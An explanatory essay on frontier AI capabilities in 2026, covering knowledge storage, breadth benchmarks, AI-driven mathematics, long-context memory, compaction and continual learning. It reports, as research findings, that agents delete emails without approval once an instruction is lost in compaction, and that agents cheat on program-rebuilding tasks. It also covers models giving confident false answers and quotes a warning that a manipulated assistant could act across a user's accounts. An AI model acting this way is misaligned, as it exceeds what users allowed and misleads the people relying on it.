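Frontier models are trained on far more text than a person could read. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for two hours a day over 60 years gets through about 630 million words, or 840 million tokens. Qwen3's training text is about 43,000 times as long. However, people learn much more from each page, and they also learn by watching, talking and doing.

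### How much the weights can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training models on random strings. Random text has no patterns, so a model can only predict it by remembering it. A token drawn uniformly from V possibilities takes log₂ V bits to specify. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability p, specifying it takes only −log₂ p bits, and the difference is how much the model has memorised. The researchers trained models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights on larger and larger datasets until the total amount memorised stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

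Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, from training on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits when models had to memorise random labels. The figure for ordinary knowledge is therefore uncertain, but a few bits per weight is a reasonable guess.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the trillion weights of Mistral Large 4 could store 450 gigabytes. That is about 15 times the plain text of English Wikipedia, which has about 5 billion words, or roughly 30 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the model is nearly 700 times as large as the largest one in the experiment.

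Divided among 36 trillion tokens of training text, the same capacity comes to a tenth of a bit per token, whereas even well-compressed English needs several bits. Genewein and colleagues are right that models memorise a lot of the internet, but a model of this size could store only a few per cent of a collection that large word for word. Training tends to preserve what appears often or helps with many predictions, so a fact that appears once in an obscure document is easily lost.

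### Three tests of breadth

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. It includes only questions that two other specialists answered correctly and most skilled non-specialists got wrong.

The non-specialists' scores show that breadth is hard for people. They scored 34% on the full collection, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. OpenAI later asked people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions in their own fields, and they scored about 70%. Models now score so high that errors in the questions matter. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that 5–10% of the questions might be invalid, so differences between scores above 90% mean little.

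Humanity's Last Exam is much broader, with 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, though about four in ten are mathematical. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published it in January 2025. They collected questions from nearly a thousand contributors and kept only the questions that the leading models of the time failed. Nobody has a representative human score for the whole exam, since measuring one would require specialists in every subject.

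The main fault of Humanity's Last Exam is wrong answer keys. FutureHouse, a research organisation, examined its chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that 29% had official answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's creators put the rate of expert disagreement in a similar set at about 18%. The selection method helps explain these errors. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 of these, which then went to expert reviewers. If only 3% of the 70,000, or 2,100, had a wrong answer key, nearly all of them would have reached the reviewers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers would then have had to find wrong answer keys in about 16% of the questions they received.

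GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests work products instead of exam answers. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

The tasks come with full instructions and usually allow one attempt, so they leave out much of a real job, such as finding out what a client wants. The grading is also partly subjective, since two human graders agree only about 71% of the time.

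| Test | Human comparison | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | About 70%, by specialists in their own fields | 94.6%, Claude Mythos Preview (April) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | 56.8%, or 64.7% with tools, Claude Mythos Preview (April) |
| GDPval | Direct comparison with a professional's work | As good or better in 83% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 (March) |

These are the developers' own figures, and they predate the models released in the second half of the year. No person could come close to these results on all three tests. As of late 2026, frontier models therefore have the digital advantage of expert knowledge in many fields.

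### Holding fields and combining them

A model could pass all these tests by using one field at a time. Knowing two fields doesn't guarantee that it will combine them by using knowledge from one to solve a problem in the other.

In a well-known human example from 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, without performing an experiment. He noticed that medical papers linked the disease to thick blood and constricted blood vessels, and that nutrition papers reported that fish oil counteracted both. Hardly anyone read both groups of papers, and nobody had suggested the treatment before.

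In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models had not found connections that led to discoveries. He argued that a person who had memorised as much human knowledge as these models would surely have noticed some.

One answer is that a connection is hard to find unless something prompts the search. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless, and a deployed model normally computes nothing until a user asks a question. Another possibility is that models lacked some ability that experts have, and more knowledge alone wouldn't have made up for it.

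In October 2025, the evidence still favoured Patel. OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. Finding them was useful and depended on the model's breadth.

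### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest counterexample is from May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). Erdős had conjectured that n points in the plane form at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs exactly one unit apart, so the number of such pairs would grow only slightly faster than n. The model disproved this by constructing sets of points with methods from algebraic number theory, a different part of mathematics. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a leading journal because the method is so new.

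On 6 October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems the model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems attempted. The average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

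Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new ideas in 38 of the families, chosen for their famous problems. Xie repeatedly found established methods used in new settings. For example, one manuscript applies a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to a question about the structure of an infinite group. Another applies a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to patterns in the prime factors of whole numbers. Xie also found manuscripts that rediscovered earlier ideas without citing them, but no new theory on the scale of the major ones of the past century.

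This is the kind of combination Patel said was missing, if the proofs are right and the connections are new. Xie's survey doesn't establish either, because AI systems did the first reading of each family, their literature searches were incomplete, and nobody compiled the formal proofs for the survey.

### What others have checked

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Such a proof is strong evidence for the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the manuscript's claim. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the formal version omits this condition. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

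OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Within days, OpenAI had revised fourteen more. Liu's research group ran its own checking program on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one.

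Understanding the proofs takes longer. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly any human had understood any of them. He was fairly confident in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, because that proof had a Lean certificate. By late November, the proofs without a Lean certificate were the most uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expected most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

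A result with more thorough independent checks followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, in 17 million lines of Lean code, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had accepted the proof.

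The certificate establishes that the proof is correct, but not who contributed which ideas. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news page, reports that the breakthrough came from combining several existing methods and that Claude suggested important ideas for doing so. Alpöge set the work's direction and admitted that he did not fully understand some methods outside his speciality. He works for the company that makes Claude, so his account of its contribution calls for some caution. Still, a correct proof that uses mathematics its human author hasn't mastered is hard to explain without a substantial contribution from the model.

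A mathematically valid proof may also fail to establish a claim as another field understands it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had shown the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. Related material claimed to give a rigorous completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires, and finds few of the new ideas that the subject needs. This is one critic's early reading, but checking the mathematics in Lean could not answer his objection.

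### The enzyme dispute

The result in biology was less clear. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a system with some features similar to those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search a very large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed an unusual repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of the 20.

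Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just completed doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding, as Scripps News also reports. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report published in the Irish Times, adds that his group had been sharing its research with Claude. If those conversations influenced the model, it may have repeated what it had learned from the group, much as GPT-5 had retrieved existing solutions to Erdős's problems. If they didn't, Claude independently found in less than a day what a specialist group already knew. Either way, the finding is a weaker example of a new discovery than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

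The function of the enzyme system is still unknown, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed. Even if the finding was fully independent, it mainly shows what many agents can achieve by searching within one field, whereas Swanson's kind of discovery draws on two.

Patel's objection was reasonable in 2023, but given the mathematical results of 2026, it largely no longer applies to problems that can be stated precisely and checked formally. It applies more to experimental science, where a promising connection still needs months of laboratory work. Much of the best evidence comes from internal models, and people usually chose the problems. Combining fields to produce new results is therefore a partial advantage as of late 2026.

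### Confident false answers

A model with broad knowledge still has gaps, and it often fills them with a plausible guess. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero when the model declines to answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

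Most models scored below zero when the test appeared in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, about 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 53 correctly and 41 incorrectly, and declined six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, had similar accuracy but a hallucination rate of about 50%, because it was much more likely to decline questions it could not answer correctly.

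Ordinary tests encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. If errors instead lose one point, a guess that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing beats declining only when p is above one half. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that grading by accuracy alone helps keep hallucinations common because it rewards guessing.

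False answers are especially harmful to people who use a model for its breadth. A chemist will often notice a mistake about chemistry but may have no way to recognize one about tax law.

### Uneven skill

A person who can do a difficult task in a field can usually do easier, related ones, but models are less predictable. In one of Liu's examples, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a number theory manuscript over 12 rounds without finding an error. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found one when run in a program where one agent proposes errors and another tests them. The older model was evidently able to recognise the error once the program structured its search.

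Explaining a proof is another related skill. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She found the manuscript bewildering because it often cited earlier work but explained little about why that work applied. A human mathematician who could prove the conjecture could normally explain the idea to her.

A model's high average score across many fields is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular task. An employer who sees a model draft a good contract can't assume it will notice a missing clause in a contract someone else wrote.

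### One model against a team

The tests of breadth compare a model with individuals, but a company or a university already employs specialists in many fields. A model's breadth is an advantage over such an organization only if the model combines the fields better, faster or more cheaply. Genewein and colleagues therefore count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on one problem with the technology of 2010.

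Teams spend a lot of effort moving knowledge between people. Ten specialists form 45 pairs, and each pair may lack a common vocabulary. A chemist with a legal problem has to recognise it as one, find the right lawyer, wait for an appointment and explain enough chemistry for the lawyer to help. People miss connections like Swanson's because they don't know there is a question to ask.

In a single model, knowledge of chemistry and law can affect the same step without being put into words. Teams of agents lose this benefit whenever they communicate in text. A written token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas each layer of a large model might pass on about 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each, or some 130,000 bits, as it processes a token. These figures are capacities, and most of the internal bits may be of little use.

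The price difference is also large. An hour-long meeting of five specialists at $100 an hour each costs $500, while a 10,000-token answer from Mistral Large 4 costs about two cents at Mistral's prices. If the decision is important, though, the user may need the same five specialists to check the answer. Their time then becomes the main cost, and the saving depends on how much faster they can check an answer than produce one.

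People on a team have knowledge and practical experience that never appeared in any training text, and they make less similar errors than copies of a single model do. They can also use a model themselves. A small firm without its own lawyer or statistician gains a lot from a model's breadth, while a large firm that employs both gains less. Breadth gives no firm a lasting lead over competitors that can rent the same model.

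## Working memory and memory across sessions

A model's broad knowledge is in its weights, but all its information about the current task is in its context window. The largest windows now hold about a million tokens, or roughly ten novels, and the best models can find almost any passage in that much text. They are less reliable when an answer depends on all of the text. Only what the software has saved carries over to the next session.

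### How attention uses the context

A procedure called attention lets a model copy a figure from page 3 while writing page 300. For each token in the window, every layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key for finding the token later and a value holding the information to pass on. When the model processes a new token, the layer also computes a query, q, and compares it with the key, k, of every token so far. Each comparison gives a score, s = q·k/√d, where d is the length of q and k. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to one (token i gets e^sᵢ divided by the sum of e^sⱼ over all tokens so far) and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

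The formula also suggests why long texts are harder. Suppose one token matters and its score is 10 points above all the others. It gets about 96% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 2% among a million. It would need a lead of about 17 points to get 96% again. Long texts don't have to cause failures, because real models have many layers, each with several sets of queries called heads, and training can sharpen the scores. But the model has to distinguish relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply as the text grows.

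### The size of the cache

The key-value cache holds these keys and values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size for one conversation:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 counts the key and the value for each token. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens would take up 328 gigabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of two B200 chips even without the model's weights.

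Reading the cache at every step also slows the model down. This model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Eight B200s could in principle generate 457 tokens a second with an empty cache but only 137 with a million tokens in it. Batching doesn't reduce the cache reading for each conversation, because each has its own cache.

Designers have therefore looked for ways to store less per token. The table uses Singh's figures for the first three models and figures from *Minima-KV* (2026) for the last. The right-hand column is only a calculation, because the older models cannot handle a million tokens.

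| Model | Design | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Each of 40 heads has its own keys and values | 0.82 MB | 819 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values | 0.33 MB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Each layer compresses keys and values into one short list | 0.07 MB | 69 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Only 16 of 64 layers use full attention | 0.07 MB | 66 GB |

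A provider can shrink the cache further by storing its numbers less precisely or discarding tokens that seem unimportant, but both can reduce the quality of the answers. Singh finds that the loss from simple rounding methods grows quickly below 4 bits per number, and that discarding tokens can cause sudden failures when an answer depends on an arbitrary earlier passage.

### Finding a passage in a long text

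A model's advertised context window is the amount of text the software accepts, which may be far more than the model can use well. In July 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that the 18 models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Yet leading models at the time were getting near-perfect scores on the usual test, in which a model has to retrieve one odd sentence hidden in a long text.

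Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) is a harder retrieval test. The model reads a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for similar pieces of writing, such as several poems on one topic, and then has to reproduce a particular one. The eight-needle version has eight easily confused requests. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*.

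| Model | MRCR v2, eight needles, near a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

The last two scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from a comparison by CodingFleet. Developers mostly run this test on their own models, so small differences between companies mean little. The drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it shows that a newer model can have a less usable context window. Willison commented that OpenAI may have solved a lasting problem with long contexts in Astra. That is a fair reading for retrieval, but the test measures how well a model finds one reply and ignores the rest.

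### Using the whole text

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions whose answers depend on nearly every line of the input. In the synthetic part, the model reads a long list of short texts, such as reviews, and might have to say how many are positive or whether the balance changed after a certain date. Labelling a single item is easy, but most models scored below 50% with 128,000 tokens of input. The researchers traced the difficulty to finding and combining the relevant items.

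Some of these failures had little to do with memory. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than chance on the synthetic part, and 56.3% of a sample of its attempts contained no answer. It tended to label the items one by one until it ran out of room. Different working methods can help. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59.2% on inputs of up to 4 million tokens when given the whole text at once, and 71.8% when run as a coding agent that worked through the text in files.

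*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, July 2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked them to find five neighbouring words in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks, but performance dropped sharply on harder versions, such as those with near-copies of the right sequence in which two words were swapped. A related task asked for all matching sequences instead of any one. Only one existed, so the answer was the same, but most models did much worse because they had to rule out everything else, though Opus improved. A short program could solve all these puzzles, so a model can avoid this weakness if it can run code.

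A problem's position in a text can matter as much as the text's length. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that MiMo-v2-Flash, a smaller model, solved 96% of problems placed at the end of a 64,000-token text and 8% of similar problems placed in the middle.

The strongest models of autumn 2026 may do better on these tests than the models the researchers used, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still describes Oolong as a test that frontier models have not saturated. As of late 2026, frontier models therefore have the advantage of a very large working memory for exact retrieval, but only partly for reasoning over everything in that memory.

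### What compaction drops

Compaction lets an agent continue once its context window is full, but *KVMem* (2026) argues that it must sometimes fail. A summary is shorter than the history, so two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later question depends on how they differed, the agent cannot answer it from the summary. A model could avoid this only by knowing in advance what it would need. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that exact numbers and exceptions to rules tend to be lost first, while the gist survives.

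The information lost in compaction may not affect the agent's score. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) forced agents to compact their context at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens while they reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs or trained small models. The timing made no measurable difference for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though the team ran each set-up only twice per task. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction.

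The agents could recover most lost details by rereading their own files. But the instructions for rebuilding programs included three rules against cheating that appeared only in the context. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule never returns. The model dropped rules even though the harness explicitly instructed it to keep constraints. Salle and colleagues suspect this happens because models write down what they need to continue, and an agent can continue without a rule. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so dropped rules did not cause it.

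Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, did find that compaction changed an agent's behaviour. They told an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the missing text was not the only cause.

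In the wider tests by Wang's team, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. Salle and colleagues found a retention rate of 81% in 44 real coding sessions. The two figures measure different things, because Wang's team mostly used smaller models and inserted one instruction into a long, unrelated history, whereas the coding sessions also included descriptions of what to build. Summaries lost only 6% of those descriptions, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Keeping such instructions in a separate list and adding it to every summary raised retention above 90% in Wang's three main scenarios.

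### Notes and searchable records

An agent can keep notes in a file and add to them as it works, instead of repeatedly rewriting one summary. OpenAI's Codex gained an experimental version of this with Astra. A note survives unchanged through any number of context windows, but it contains only what the model selected, and it may be wrong from the start. *MemReread* (2026) examined failures by small models that took notes while reading. In 90% of the failures, the model had misread the passage, and in the rest it had failed to reconcile new information with old. Such errors are hard to notice later because an incorrect note looks just like a correct one.

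A searchable store keeps the original text, so in principle nothing is lost. Codex now lets Astra search its earlier context windows, including messages and test results that were left out of the notes. The agent still has to suspect that something is missing and choose search terms that will find it. An agent that no longer has the rule about deleting emails has little reason to search for one. Salle's team saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was. This didn't improve results for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

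| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | How the loss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of goals and progress | Exact figures, exceptions, rules about conduct | The agent carries on and breaks a rule |
| Notes | Selected facts, word for word | Whatever the model misread or left out | A later session relies on a false or incomplete note |
| Searchable store | The full record | Nothing, but only a search brings it back | The agent repeats a failed attempt that is on record |

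### Memory in consumer products

Chatbots use similar methods to carry information about a user between conversations. The software writes text about the user and places relevant parts in the context window of a new conversation. The model's weights do not change.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, mostly saved facts when a user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that these entries went out of date. Since 2025, a background process has also written memories from past conversations without a request, and in June 2026 OpenAI released a much-revised version of it. The new version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement about a past trip once July is over. According to Glasp, success on OpenAI's own test of factual recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the new one, which still failed about one time in six. Users can read and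 correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but the summary is not the stored memory.

In November 2026, Google added a similar page to Gemini where users can see, edit and delete what it remembers. The page is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that it also worked on a free account abroad.

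Meta made memory a main selling point of its Muse Wonder models in October. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier with its latest Wonder* quotes the company defining "active memory" as the ability to "carry what matters to you across conversations" and bring back relevant details. Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, said the model could do this over "days, weeks, months". Neither product description includes measurements of how often the model recalls the right detail. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, notes that Meta's claims about the model have yet to hold up to outside testing.

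The outside tests of compaction study agents on single long tasks, so they don't settle how well these products work. They do give a reason to check whether a chatbot remembers restrictions as well as it remembers hobbies. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) questions the claim that such a product "knows" its user. He writes that a friend forgets and checks, whereas the stored log records the system's interpretation of what the user meant. A user who never opens the memory page may not find out that the interpretation is wrong. In *AI memory explained*, Kumari quotes a security executive's warning that someone who manipulates an assistant could make it act across every account it can reach.

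As of late 2026, frontier AI models have partial memory across sessions. In deployed products, it saves users from repeating themselves, but it keeps only some information, and users cannot easily check which.

### Comparison with human memory

A model with a good score on MRCR can exactly reproduce nearly any passage from a million tokens of text. A person would need six and a half days to read that much at eight hours a day, and few people could recite a page after one reading.

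The comparison changes over a year, because 250 working days at the same pace come to about 38 million tokens. For a single instance of Llama-3-70B, the cache for that many tokens would take up 12.6 terabytes, nearly nine times the memory of an eight-chip B200 server. People manage because they discard nearly all the wording and keep what proved important, often for decades and without rereading anything. They also distort what they keep, and two colleagues may remember the same meeting differently. But a smell or a familiar phrase can bring back something a person wasn't trying to recall, while an agent's store normally returns only what the agent searches for.

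### Remembering facts and getting better at a job

A chatbot's memory can store the fact that a client always sends its invoices late as well as a new auditor can. After a hundred audits, the auditor also notices suspicious entries in new clients' books, and may not be able to say which past case they learned this from. The chatbot's memory could hold complete records of the same hundred audits, but the model would read them with the weights it had on the first day.

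Stored text can still improve a model's work through in-context learning. It helps most when someone can put the lesson into words, as in a skill file with steps for closing a company's accounts, and less when the lesson is a judgement drawn from many untidy cases. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tests whether models can learn what they need from the fragmented, disorganised material of everyday life. GPT-5.4 solved only about 22% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting, even though the material was in its context window. The length of the material alone did not explain the poor results.

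OpenAI's three listed aims for ChatGPT's memory are to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. A system could meet all three without getting better at a task it repeats, such as drafting contracts.

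## Learning from experience after training

A lawyer who drafts contracts for a year usually gets better at it, because the work gradually changes connections in the brain. The closest equivalent for a model would be updating its weights as it works, but providers have several reasons not to do this.

### Why deployed weights stay fixed

A provider could in principle train a model on each conversation as soon as it ended. But many users share one set of weights, so a correction for one user would change the answers everyone else gets. A separate copy of the weights for each user would be about a terabyte for a model like Mistral Large 4, and each answer would cost much more because the provider could no longer process different users' requests in the same batch.

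Developers also test a model before they release it, and every later change to the weights would make those tests less informative. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a model that learns on the job could gain dangerous capabilities after release. Users could also deliberately teach it falsehoods.

Even a developer who accepted these risks would face catastrophic forgetting, in which new training badly damages what a network learned earlier. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to numbers, then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to solve the first set of problems.

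A model with only two weights shows why this happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1. It has learned an old task, in which the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Training it on a new task, in which (1, 0) should give 3, raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged because the second input is 0. The model now gets the new task right, but it gives 4 instead of 2 for the old inputs.

The model could have learned both tasks, since the weights 3 and −1 solve them both. Training missed this solution because the new data didn't measure the damage to the old task. A large network has far more weights, but they also serve many skills at once. Pretraining largely avoids the problem by mixing subjects in each batch, so if a change helps with chemistry but harms law, the error on the law text rises immediately.

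### Four ways to reduce forgetting

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, training on the old example as well gives the weights 3 and −1. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues used replay to train an existing model with 10 billion weights on a new collection of text. With 5% old text and a carefully chosen step size, the model did about as well as one trained from scratch on both collections. Each collection had hundreds of billions of tokens, so the method suits occasional large updates, which take less compute than retraining from scratch, but doesn't let a model learn from one afternoon's work.

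*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) applied replay to the experience of deployed agents. Updating the weights worked better than in-context learning on one adversarial task, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often this would be true on other tasks.

A second approach freezes the original weights and trains a small added module. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common version, the program leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the network uses W + BA. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the module contains 256,000 weights, 0.4% as many. A provider can store one module per customer and remove it to restore the original model exactly.

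Dan Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full training in 2024, mainly on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Models trained with LoRA forgot less but usually also learned less about programming and mathematics. Freezing the original weights doesn't prevent forgetting while the module is on, because the module also changes the network's outputs on old tasks.

Test-time training lets a model adjust some of its weights while it reads. The model predicts each next token of the user's text, and a training step uses its errors to update the weights before it continues. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tested this with a model of 3 billion weights. Its predictions improved with longer texts about as much as a full-attention model's, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at retrieving exact details, because it had compressed the text into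 a limited number of weights. Software normally discards the weight changes at the end of the text, so test-time training becomes continual learning only if something useful is kept for later tasks.

Other designs build a trainable memory into the network. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) used a layer with many memory slots, where each token reads only a few. When new facts arrive, training changes only the slots that the model reads much more often for those facts than for ordinary text. In a model with about 1.3 billion weights, this training lowered the score on an older question-answering test by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% when training changed all the weights. The model only had to learn isolated facts, which is easier than getting better at a job.

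Mistral Large 4 has about 100 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments. Forgetting might be less severe in a larger model because it has more capacity to store skills separately. But testing a method on a frontier model costs far more, and customers would notice even a small loss of existing skills.

### Continual Learning Bench

Most attempts to let agents learn from experience save text and leave the weights unchanged. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests how much this helps. It has six tasks, each a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. Domain experts checked that the structure was realistic and learnable. A model cannot know this structure from pretraining, so a system has to discover it while working.

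| Task | Problems | Hidden structure | Learning by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Clear and steady |
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | Growth patterns of each store | Clear from the third problem |
| Database questions | 40 | What the tables and codes mean | Mostly fewer complete failures |
| Software repair | 19 | Layout of one program's code | Very little |
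| Poker | 120 | Weaknesses of a fixed opponent | Very little |
| Patient survival estimates | 20 | Patterns across clinical studies | Very little |

In the database task, an agent answers questions about product reviews stored under obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

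A strong model might do well on such a task without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience (stateful) and once starting fresh on every problem (stateless). They calculated

gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) ÷ (maximum reward − stateless reward)

using average rewards. If an agent saves 40% of its queries when it starts fresh and 55% with experience, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. A gain of 100% is out of reach in practice, because no system has any experience on the first problem and finding the structure takes time.

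The simplest systems kept the whole history in the context window and relied on in-context learning. Others used a notepad that the model rewrote as it worked. Others used Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, or ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons. Claude Code and Codex kept one long conversation with compaction.

| How the system kept its experience | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
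|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent | 23.9% | 14.6% |
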